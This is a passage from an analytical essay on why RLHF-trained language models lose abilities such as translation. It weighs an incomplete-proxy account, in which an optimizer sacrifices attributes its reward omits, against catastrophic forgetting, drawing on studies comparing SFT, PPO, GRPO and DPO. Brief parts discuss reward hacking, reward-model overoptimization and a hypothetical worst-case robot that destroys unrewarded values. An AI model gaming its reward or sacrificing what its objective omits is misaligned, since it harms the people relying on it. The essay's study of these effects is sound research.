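A more basic difference between a KL budget and the resource in Theorem 1 is that keeping translation unchanged uses none of the budget, because the penalty applies only to change. Ruining translation would therefore free none of the budget for stories. If the penalty covered translation prompts, ruining translation would increase the penalty.

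Training time is scarce in a looser sense, since updates spent maintaining translation could have gone to improving stories. But this tradeoff assumes that translation erodes without maintenance, so it can't explain the erosion.

### Whether a pretrained model has any slack

Even a real resource limit leads to early losses only if the starting model is on or near the frontier, the set of states where nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. The best reason to think a pretrained model starts there is that pretraining has already adjusted its weights to predict a vast range of text, so most changes to them will now make the predictions worse.

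A model is on the frontier only if every change that raises reward, not just most of them, would reduce some other ability. Developers often improve a model by training it on more text without making it larger, which would be impossible if the model had already reached the limit of what its weights could do. PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag with the same number of parameters. The starting model for RLHF therefore looks more like the feed at (3, 3, 3, 3), at least for some abilities. These gains don't show how much slack there is for translation, because different abilities could depend on different parts of a network.

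A weaker version of the argument does not require an absolute frontier. PPO changes the weights in small steps toward higher reward, and those steps may damage translation even if other steps could raise reward without damaging it. This is plausible, but Theorem 1 does not show it. The theorem compares the states a robot could reach, and its proof works only where reducing one thing allows another to increase.

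### Trade-off and neglect

These difficulties separate two versions of the incomplete-proxy explanation. In the trade-off form, the optimizer gains reward by giving up the ability, like the teacher who drops creative problem-solving to make time for test preparation. In the neglect form, the ability drifts because nothing in the reward protects it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that has learned to carry boxes across a room and then finds a vase in its path. Breaking the vase does not help it move boxes, but its reward depends only on the boxes, so it has no reason to go around the vase and knocks it over.

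Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers both an efficient robot and a worst-case one. They define an efficient robot as one that does not destroy resources. It may reduce diversity in a feed, but only to increase revenue or engagement. The worst-case robot does enormous damage to an attribute the proxy leaves out in exchange for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only plan that guarantees no loss from that robot is to switch it off immediately.

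The theorems support the trade-off form. Their proofs show that full optimization sacrifices attributes the reward omits because doing so increases the reward. The theorems are also compatible with neglect, but they don't predict it. An ability the reward doesn't protect could improve as easily as decline, so neglect alone can't explain why InstructGPT's translation got worse.

Supporters of the neglect form would naturally add that a trained network's abilities are delicate, so most changes harm them. But this is also the central premise of the forgetting explanation. The two explanations then describe nearly the same event, in which training disturbed the weights that translation needed and the reward contained nothing to restore them. They still differ in emphasis. Supporters of the neglect form will blame the omission and want to add translation to the objective, while supporters of the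 forgetting explanation will point out that imitating frog stories omits translation too, and will look for training methods that disturb the weights less.

Restoring translation performance would help distinguish the two forms of the incomplete-proxy explanation. It should lower the reward if the model gained reward by getting worse at translation, but should lower it little or not at all if training only neglected translation. The trade-off form would be more worrying, because a stronger optimizer would find more such trade-offs and take them further.

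### Who has applied the theory to RLHF

The link between these theorems and benchmark regressions is largely informal. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, called the paper a nice formalization of Russell's point and read it as describing a trade-off, in which an AI system will take the resources that supported a forgotten attribute and use them elsewhere. Shah was discussing future AI systems in general, and in the comments on the same issue doubted that maximizing a utility function in the real world is a good default model of them.

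*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the theorems to explain overoptimization of the reward model in RLHF, not benchmark regressions. It also notes that such results assume access to the true reward, which developers using RLHF may not have.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) present a theory that covers rewards learned from human comparisons. They say it is unclear whether the scenarios in earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, are easy to avoid. In their theory, the danger comes from extraordinary competence, while simple or random behavior is safe. A model that gets worse at translating French has lost competence, so even a clear case of the trade-off form would only partly resemble their catastrophes.

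*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) is the closest experimental application, though its models are now old. It replaced the learned reward with a hand-designed one that included a component for relevance and treated different types of query differently. It trained models on this reward with PPO and tested them on SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks. Removing any of the components made the alignment tax clearly worse. The incomplete-proxy explanation predicts this, since a reward that covered less did more damage. But a reward with fewer components may also have pushed the models further from their starting point, and forgetting would then produce the same result. Relevance also helps with most tasks, so the experiment does not show that omitting something narrower, such as translation, has the same effect.

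### The theory's own remedies

The most direct remedy is to include more attributes in the proxy. In the feed example, final utility is 10 with one attribute in the proxy, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. However, any attribute still left out falls to zero. With three attributes in the proxy, the feed ends with higher utility than at its starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7), but it has no community well-being.

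Some current versions of RLHF can express a fuller objective. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies training that maximizes one reward while enforcing minimum standards on others. A developer could in principle make translation one of those standards. Marklund and colleagues argue that a complete reward is out of reach for very capable agents, because a designer can patch each failure after finding it but cannot list them all beforehand. Benchmarks are an easier case because developers already know which skills they test. But a translation benchmark used as a standard could itself become a target, with its own gap between the score and good translation.

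Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue has seven times the sensitivity of diversity, so a proxy made of A and B is the right choice for now. They prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, an efficient robot will improve utility as long as it stays close to the current state. The person has to check often and update the proxy before the robot moves too far. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all the sensitivities are equal, so the guarantee no longer holds and the person should switch the robot off.

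In a 2021 podcast interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell described proxies used this way as local directions of improvement that need not define what people want in the long run. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a method for the updating step. It corrects a faulty proxy with human preferences and does substantially better than standard RLHF on a benchmark of reward hacking. For translation, though, an update helps only if someone notices the decline and adds translation to the comparisons.

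The remaining remedy is to limit the robot's impact. If the robot must hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, any gain in a suitably designed proxy is a gain in utility. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) proposes a way to get similar caution without a fixed rule: machines should be uncertain about what people want, which would lead them to avoid changing things whose value they do not know. RLHF's KL penalty is a cruder limit. Marklund and colleagues list staying close to a base model and stopping early as the two usual ways of restraining an optimizer, and prove that some amount of restraint can make an imperfect proxy useful. But PPO's penalty applies to answers on the training prompts, so it does not hold translation performance constant.

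How far a robot can raise utility under an impact limit depends on how much of the budget is unused. From (1, 1, 7, 7), a robot that has to leave C and D alone cannot improve the feed, because those two attributes already use 98 of the 100 units and A and B use the other 2. From (3, 3, 3, 3), the same rule still allows utility to rise from 12 to 18.8. This suggests a way to test for a binding constraint in a language model. If developers can raise the reward as far as PPO did while keeping translation at its starting level, the reward gain did not require the loss in translation.

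## The case that the losses are ordinary forgetting

Forgetting can explain the losses without any scarce resource, as long as several abilities share the same weights. Lin and colleagues state this explanation most plainly, writing that the "alignment tax is inherently a catastrophic forgetting issue". They offer this as a reason to try remedies from research on forgetting, not as an experimental result.

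Other sources differ on how much of the alignment tax counts as forgetting. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as the fall in a model's average benchmark score after preference training. By that definition, every benchmark regression is forgetting, whatever its cause. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes only "a substantial part" of the tax to forgetting, and lists poorly specified objectives, the choice of data and the sensitivity of benchmarks among the other possible causes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rejects equating the two and uses "forgetting" only for knowledge that training has destroyed. The main argument that the losses are forgetting relies on a mechanism called interference.

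### How training on one thing disturbs another

A simple model has two weights, both equal to 1. It multiplies each weight by a feature of the input and adds the results. On an old example with both features, (1, 1), the model correctly answers 2. On a new example with only the first feature, (1, 0), it answers 1, but the correct answer is 0. A training step halves that error by lowering the first weight to 0.5. The model's answer to the old example is now 1.5, although the old example played no part in the step. If the old example had used only the second feature, the model's answer to it would have stayed the same.

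The change follows a simple rule:

change in old output = − step size × overlap × error on the new example

Here the step size is 0.5, the overlap between the two inputs is 1 and the error is 1, so the old output falls by 0.5. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the version that Ren and Sutherland derived for language models. In that version, the overlap measures how far two inputs depend on the same weights, and the gradient of the training objective, the direction in which the objective pushes the output, replaces the error. Training on a reward instead of imitation changes the direction and size of the push, but the push still affects other inputs through the shared weights.

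Interference can also improve an ability. Sun and colleagues explain that an update harms an ability only if it moves the weights in a direction that raises the error on that ability. Interference is therefore consistent with InstructGPT gaining on RTE while losing on translation. But unless someone measures the gradients beforehand, a supporter of this explanation could attribute any gain or loss to interference.

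Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that disturbance matters separately from what the model gains. They sorted preference pairs into groups, in one case by the gap between the per-token average probabilities that the starting model gave to the preferred and rejected answers, and trained a model on each group with DPO. Training on the group with the smallest gaps lowered the average score on general tests by 0.08 points, while training on a group with much larger gaps lowered it by 0.84 points. Accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers rose by 3.33 points in both cases. The larger loss therefore came with no additional gain in alignment, though both losses are small.

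Sorting the preference data by vocabulary gave a less clear result. Kim and colleagues argue that data with a vocabulary similar to the general tests should interfere more, because it uses the same weights. But the losses did not clearly rise with similarity. From the least similar group to the most, they were 0.95, 1.43, 0.73 and 0.84 points. Similar vocabulary seems to be a poor predictor of shared weights. A French news article has few words in common with an English chat prompt, so its vocabulary would not have predicted InstructGPT's loss on translation.

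### Abilities that a model keeps but stops using

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that fine-tuning skews which task a model infers from its prompt. After training on chat requests, for example, a model might discuss a French article when the user wanted a translation. The model would still be able to translate, and a different prompt could bring out that ability.

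Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of their models fine-tuned to reason in Greek scored about 3 points lower on common sense. The deficit came from how the test elicited answers, although it looked like forgetting. It arose because fine-tuning had changed how the models expressed the ability in long responses.

InstructGPT's results only partly fit this account. Solved examples in the prompt restored the SFT model's score on DROP but barely improved the PPO model's translation. A model that has read 15 worked translations almost certainly recognizes the task. A different prompt might have helped more, but misreading the task is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

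Brief retraining is another way to look for a hidden ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" of new behavior and rarely altered the underlying abilities, which a few more training steps could restore.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as birthday, university and employer. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and afterwards about 20,000 new ones. In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

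Zheng and colleagues then briefly retrained the damaged model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for a model taken from the first 150 steps and to 96% for one taken at the end of the final stage. Retraining could not have taught the model the birthdays of the people in the test half, so most of the apparent loss was what they call spurious forgetting, in which a model retains knowledge but can no longer apply it to the task.

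Their measurements of the weights suggest that the collapse was so quick because early training on the new people was undoing the earlier question-answering stage. In the first 150 steps, the weights moved in nearly the same set of directions as when the model had learned to answer questions about the original people, but the gradients for the two groups pointed opposite ways. Freezing the lowest layers of the network raised the final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, which suggests that much of the undoing happened there. Zheng and colleagues also saw scores fall and rebound in larger chat models, including one model's score for refusing harmful requests.

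In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a small correcting network, about 0.13% of the size of the main model, to fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B without changing the damaged weights. The average score on 15 general tests reached 93.4% of the original models' average. A network that small could not have stored most of what the tests require, so the fine-tuned weights must have kept much of it. But the repair method learned from labeled examples of general tasks, so some of the recovery may be new learning.

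### When hidden knowledge becomes lost knowledge

Some forgetting is a real loss of ability. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only half of its rules. The models quickly stopped producing sentences with the missing rules. They could still interpret those rules in a text, and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

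Varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, showed that the loss of behavior and the loss of understanding have different causes. If every step pushes a weight the same way, the distance it travels after t steps is proportional to the learning rate times t. If the pushes are random, many cancel, and the distance is proportional to the learning rate times √t. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make a steady change take 10 times as many steps and a random one 100 times as many. Over a tenfold range of learning rates, the loss of behavior followed the steady pattern and the loss of understanding followed the random one. The training data consistently pushed the model away from following the missing rules, while noise in the updates degraded its understanding of them.

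Luo and colleagues also pretrained a model on English and French text and then trained it on English alone. Within 100 steps, it was no longer writing French well. If French text returned to the training data by about that point, the model recovered its French immediately, but after longer training on English it relearned the language much less readily. This is the closest parallel to InstructGPT's translation loss, since InstructGPT's training data was also almost entirely in English. Luo and colleagues trained their model only to predict text, without any reward.

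### Collapse, recovery and erosion

In these experiments, models recovered the old ability only after seeing old material again. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can also recover old facts while training only on new ones, and explained how this happens.

They also used invented biographies of people in two groups, A and B, with 2,000 people in each. For each attribute, such as hometown, they split the possible answers into two halves, so that group A's hometowns all came from one list of cities and group B's from another. After a small network had learned both groups, they trained it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group A fell to 53% by step 30, while recall of group B barely changed. Group A's recall then climbed back to 93% as the network learned the new people, before slowly declining to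 75%.

When the new people's answers came from both halves, the collapse disappeared and only a slow decline remained. The training objective was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the data.

Even at the lowest point, the network still distinguished the people in group A from one another. For 97% of the group A facts, the correct answer ranked first among group A's possible answers. But the network had become so biased toward group B's cities that they outscored the correct ones.

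Palit and colleagues reproduced this in a much simpler model, in which each fact has a key, a list of numbers representing the question. Every key combines a component that all facts share with a component of its own:

key = √α · shared part + √(1 − α) · own part

The value of α sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about hometowns, for instance, share most of their wording and differ in the name. The model turns a key into a hidden state, the internal numbers from which it reads off an answer. A training step on a new fact moves every old hidden state too, in proportion to the overlap between the keys, which is about α. Adding up the effects of all the new facts gives

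rate of change of an old hidden state ≈ −α × average error on the new facts

Errors about which city is correct differ from person to person and largely cancel in the average. But at first the model puts too much probability on group A's half for every new fact. This shared error survives the averaging and moves all the old hidden states in the same direction. With α at 0.5 and 128 new facts, as in their simulations, the shared error enters every hidden state with weight 0.5, while a new fact's own error enters its own state with weight 1/128. The shared error therefore has 64 times the weight, which is why the old facts collapse before the model has learned the new ones.

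The recovery depends on normalization, a standard operation in language models that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, rescaling shrinks the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another. If the shift were 1.1 times as long as that part and at right angles to it, rescaling would shrink that part by about a third, roughly the reduction Palit and colleagues measured at the lowest point of the collapse.

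Early in training this shrinkage helps with the new facts, because their own parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, their own parts point to the right answers and the shift gets in the way. In their equation, the shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of

(size of own part × shared margin) − (size of shift × own margin)

A margin measures how much a direction favors the correct new answers over the model's current guesses. The own margin starts negative, so the shift grows. When the own margin turns positive and the shared margin is close to zero, training removes the shift from every hidden state, including those of the old facts. Without normalization, the own-margin term vanishes, and in the simulations the model never recovered the old facts.

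The gradual decline has a different cause. Each old key also overlaps slightly, by chance, with the individual parts of the new keys, and nothing in the equations reverses the resulting movements. When the simple model got a group A fact wrong, it gave the most similar new fact's answer twice as often as a random new fact's answer. In the network trained on biographies, subtracting the common shift from the outputs when recall was lowest raised recall from 53% to 99%, leaving only the gradual decline.

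### Removing one direction from each weight update

Palit and colleagues next tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model pretrained on real text. They tracked 422 facts, of which the model recalled 87% before fine-tuning. In one run, they fine-tuned it on facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages. In another, they fine-tuned it on which companies make certain real products.

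At several points, the researchers calculated how each of 112 weight matrices had changed since the start of fine-tuning and subtracted the strongest direction of that change (its top singular component). This direction typically accounted for about 15% of the change's squared size. The table shows the share of facts the model recalled before and after the subtraction.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, before | Old facts, after | New facts, before | New facts, after |
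|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Subtracting a random direction of the same size left recall of the old facts unchanged. The edit also kept the model's error on ordinary text close to its level before fine-tuning, so it protected more than the tracked facts.

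The edit doesn't seem to merely rewind training, although it removes some of the new learning. The edited model recalled 66% of the product facts and 79% of the old facts. When the unedited model first reached 66% on the product facts, it recalled 72% of the old facts.

The model's recall of the old facts partly recovered during training when the new facts were about invented people, but it kept declining when they were about real products, even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the clues in products about their makers. A car model suggests a carmaker, so the shared direction keeps improving the answers and training never removes it. This part of the evidence is less secure, because the two sets of new facts differ in other ways and the experiment covered only one pretrained model.

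### What carries over to RLHF

These experiments show that a loss like InstructGPT's can arise without any proxy for human judgment, and they suggest how RLHF could cause such a loss. The answers that raters prefer share features such as a helpful tone and addressing the user directly, so training on them could push many hidden states the same way. A friendly tone also continues to earn reward on new prompts, much as the kind of product continues to help predict its maker, so training might never reverse the shift. OpenLLaMA's translation and reading scores fell throughout its ten rounds without rebounding, as we would expect if the shift were never reversed. But Palit and colleagues did not study a model trained with RLHF, so the parallel is a hypothesis.

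A falling benchmark score could then combine a temporary loss of access with lasting erosion, and the mixture would affect how well a remedy works. In Palit and colleagues' simple model, rehearsing 16 of the 128 old facts during training mostly prevented the temporary loss but did little about erosion. It raised the lowest recall of the unrehearsed facts from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

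The product experiment also makes ordinary forgetting harder to distinguish from the incomplete-proxy explanation. Removing the shared direction restored the old facts but cut recall of the new ones from 100% to 66%, so the direction that hid the old facts was also helping with the new task. This resembles the trade-off form, and interference could therefore be how an optimizer gives up one ability to gain another.

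The best objection to the forgetting explanation is that most of the experiments teach facts or restrict a model's text, and a reward learned from preferences may behave differently. Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning. Even if interference causes the damage in RLHF, the reward still drives the training updates, and a reward that included translation would counteract a decline in translation. Supporters of the neglect form can also cite the slow drift in Luo and colleagues' models as evidence, since it eroded an ability that nothing in the objective protected.

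Defenders of the forgetting explanation can reply with the biography experiment. Group A was missing from the training data both when its facts collapsed and when they declined slowly, so omission does not explain the difference. Interference also occurs in training methods other than imitation. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends its analysis of how training on one example affects another from supervised fine-tuning to DPO and to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that models for images and text still lose earlier skills when they learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. Several other studies, however, found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

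The forgetting explanation is weakest for InstructGPT itself, where most of the translation loss appeared only after PPO. It holds only if PPO changed the model far more than imitation training did, a difference that KL divergence might measure.

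## Whether the reward or any change to the model causes the loss

If forgetting depends only on how far training moves a model, imitation and reinforcement learning that move it equally far should do equal damage, whereas reinforcement learning should do more if pursuing an incomplete reward is itself harmful. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the two methods, and most find that reinforcement learning does less damage. This favors the forgetting explanation, but InstructGPT's translation scores showed the opposite pattern.

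### The same skill with smaller losses

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained the open model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by SFT and some by GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming.

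Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task while barely changing scores on the six benchmarks. SFT lowered those scores substantially for the same accuracy on the new task, and in mathematics they fell sharply after even a small gain. Because the comparison is at equal accuracy, the losses were smaller under reinforcement learning not simply because the model had learned less.

Answer format is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical representations. A model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the starting model, while an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

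Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same ordering in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks, then measured its average loss on the other two, a mathematics test and two safety tests. The SFT models imitated correct answers from a much larger Llama model. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward that a program could check. These are the results for the two largest models, in percentage points:

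| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | none (rose 0.2) |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | none (rose 0.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction-following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
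| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | none (rose 0.3) |

Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy on it by 60 points, and the other scores did not fall. This is some evidence against the trade-off form of the incomplete-proxy explanation, since it suggests that Llama could improve on one task without getting worse at others. But Countdown is a narrow skill, and a reward for pleasing people in general might require changing the model much more.

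### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in several ways besides having a reward. It trains on-policy, on answers the model has just produced. It usually makes bad answers less likely as well as good ones more likely, and it often includes a KL penalty.

Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and found about the same balance of gains and losses, except in Llama models trained on instruction-following. Shenfeld and colleagues stopped training the model against bad answers, so it only imitated its own correct ones. It learned and forgot about as much as with GRPO. They also tried SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and its losses resembled those of SFT. Both groups conclude that on-policy data is the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less.

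The data does not have to be completely fresh. When Chen and colleagues trained models on correct answers that the models themselves had generated before training began, the models forgot severely. When the models generated a new set at the start of each pass, they lost little or nothing.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives one theoretical explanation for the difference by treating a model's output as a mixture of old and new behavior. SFT fits only the new examples, so the best fit gives the old behavior no weight. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at a mixture that still contains the old behavior, so part of its advantage comes from its target. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cautions that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as on the training objectives.

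### Forgetting and distance

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the benefit of on-policy data to how far training on it moves the model. They tested this in a toy task small enough for about 500 training runs per method. They first trained a small network to label pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. A digit label counted as correct if it was odd for an odd digit or even for an even one, so the network could label a 2 as a 4 without penalty.

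This rule allows many perfect solutions at different distances from the starting network. Suppose the network initially gives one even digit a 30% probability of the label 2, 20% of the label 4 and 50% of odd labels. Removing the odd labels while keeping the ratio of 2 to 4 gives 60% and 40%, at a KL divergence of 0.69 from the start. Always answering 4 is equally correct but has a KL divergence of 1.61. On-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward tends toward the nearer solution because it strengthens correct answers in proportion to how often the model already gives them, whereas SFT moves the model toward whatever labels the trainer supplies. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning reaches the nearest perfect solution.

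In the toy task, forgetting followed the same curve against KL divergence for both training methods. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well, with R² values from 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, the quadratic fit to KL divergence had an R² of 0.71.

For these figures, Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the KL divergence over the starting model's answers, whereas InstructGPT's penalty averages it over the trained model's. In the toy task, InstructGPT's version did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

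To go beyond correlation, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each digit, the perfect solution nearest to the starting network and drew labels from it. They then trained a network to imitate those "oracle" labels. It kept more of its accuracy on clothing than the networks trained by reinforcement learning did, although its training used no reward. In another run, a network trained to imitate the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning matched it on both tasks. In this setting, then, how much accuracy a network lost depended on the solution that training reached, whether or not training used a reward. The oracle test covers only the toy task, where the nearest solution has a simple formula.

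Evidence from other language models is weaker. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. The square of that correlation, 0.27, is the closest equivalent of an R², although a linear fit is not strictly comparable to a quadratic one.

In their detailed results for two small models, a larger KL divergence did not always come with a larger loss. GRPO had the smallest KL divergence and the smallest loss in all six combinations of model and task. But of the two imitation methods, one using a larger model's answers and the other using the model's own earlier answers, the one with the larger KL divergence lost less in four of the six. Llama 1B had a KL divergence of 71 after learning Countdown by reinforcement learning and lost nothing on other tasks, whereas Qwen 1.5B had a KL divergence of only 3 after imitating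 its own answers to general-knowledge questions and lost 14 points. These divergences come from different prompts, so they may not be comparable.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also reports mixed results. A larger KL divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each correlation was based on only six data points. KL divergence therefore seems good at predicting that reinforcement learning will cause less forgetting than imitation, but unreliable for ranking two kinds of imitation.

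### Preference optimization and the abilities that fell most

On-policy data cannot be the only thing that limits forgetting, because DPO doesn't use it and still causes little forgetting. Thede and colleagues repeated their comparison of DPO with fine-tuning on example answers, matching the number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. Scores fell by up to 12.66% on average after fine-tuning on example answers and by 2.71% after DPO.

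The comparison matched training conditions but not how much each model learned, so the DPO models may have forgotten less partly because they learned less. Another likely reason is that DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of the starting model during training, which discourages large changes. SimPO doesn't use such a copy, which may be why its forgetting was similar to that of SFT.

Thede and colleagues also broke the losses down by type. The Llama models' multilingual scores fell by 29.4% after fine-tuning on legal examples, and even DPO caused multilingual losses of about 9%. Some of the largest changes were in behavior. The Gemma models became 55% less likely to comply with underspecified requests, and the wordiness of Llama's and Gemma's answers fell by more than a third. Factual knowledge and skills such as mathematics and coding fell by 4% in Llama and 11% in Gemma. The ability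 to answer questions about a supplied text declined only slightly.

The change in reading comprehension is small, unlike InstructGPT's large losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. This difference makes it more plausible that answer format contributed to InstructGPT's losses.

### Losses under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can still erode an ability that its reward omits without causing a general decline. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text, only on reasoning problems with checkable answers. Its score for segmentation, or marking out an object in an image, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. Its scores rose on seven of the eight other benchmarks, including several in mathematics, and fell by less than a point on the eighth.

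*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* found broader damage after training a similar model on five visual tasks in sequence. The average score on 11 outside benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 44.9 with SFT and to between 50.9 and 53.1 with reinforcement learning, depending on the method. But on a test about real-world photographs, GRPO lost 21 points and SFT lost 17, while two other reinforcement learning methods lost 7 and 8. So reinforcement learning can damage a particular ability more than SFT does, even when it lowers the average score less.

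Reinforcement learning can also restore abilities lost during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate worked reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model's average on six tests of other abilities, including truthfulness, safety and instruction-following, peaked at 55.3 during SFT and fell to 51.1 by the end. Reinforcement learning brought it back to 54.6, even though the reward did not cover those abilities. In their more controlled experiments, reinforcement learning restored lost performance only if it started within a certain range of SFT steps, and it rarely took the model above its earlier peak.

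### Why InstructGPT went the other way

InstructGPT's PPO training was on-policy and included a KL penalty, so from these studies we would expect mild losses. But scores on translation and SQuADv2 fell far more with PPO than with SFT.

Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests. Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested translation or SQuADv2-style reading comprehension. Two of the six benchmarks in *RL's Razor*, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, also appear in InstructGPT's results, and on those two PPO hardly looks like an exception to the newer findings. If multilingual abilities are unusually easy to lose, the newer studies may have missed the kind of loss that was largest in InstructGPT. That would explain why the loss was large, but not why PPO did more damage than SFT.

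InstructGPT's comparison between PPO and SFT also involves models of unequal skill. OpenAI trained the PPO model specifically to earn a higher reward than the SFT model. An SFT model that contractors liked as much as the PPO model might have lost even more translation ability, but the published results don't include one.

Longer training alone seems insufficient to explain OpenLLaMA's losses, although they grew over ten rounds. Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs used at least 10,000 prompts, with five answers to each and two passes, so each model trained on about 100,000 answers or more and usually lost little. OpenLLaMA trained on about 20,000 and still declined. Its rejection sampling was also similar to the repeated self-imitation that Chen and colleagues found nearly harmless.

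One clear difference is that OpenLLaMA and InstructGPT used learned rewards. With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO gets no signal from the reward once every answer in a group is correct, because none scores above the average. A learned reward can nearly always score one answer above another, so it continues to change the model. Without a penalty, the optimum under a learned reward is to give all the probability to the single highest-scoring answer. If the starting model would have written that answer one time in a million, the KL divergence is 13.8. If half the starting model's answers were correct, keeping all the correct ones gives a divergence of only 0.69. PPO's penalty keeps the model far from the extreme, but the reward still favors moving toward it. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof covers only right-or-wrong rewards.

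A learned reward does not always cause large losses. Thede and colleagues also trained three models with GRPO and a learned reward on about 41,000 legal examples, and scores fell by about 4% on average, similar to the drop with DPO. The Llama model lost more in instruction-following and output format. The training made only one pass through the data, and none of these studies trained the same model with both kinds of reward, so the effect of the reward's type is uncertain.

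Training length and the type of reward may both matter because they affect how far the model moves from its starting point. The newer studies mostly started with models that could already follow instructions and taught them a further skill. OpenAI was turning a text-continuation model into an assistant, although SFT had made some of that change before PPO began. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already produced.

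If PPO left InstructGPT closer to GPT-3 than SFT did, especially on translation prompts, distance from GPT-3 could not explain why PPO did more harm.

### What a correlation with KL divergence can show

The toy experiments do count against the trade-off form of the incomplete-proxy explanation. At a given KL divergence, networks trained with a reward learned more of the new task than networks trained by imitation, but forgot no more of the old one. If the extra accuracy had come from giving up the old skill, they should have forgotten more.

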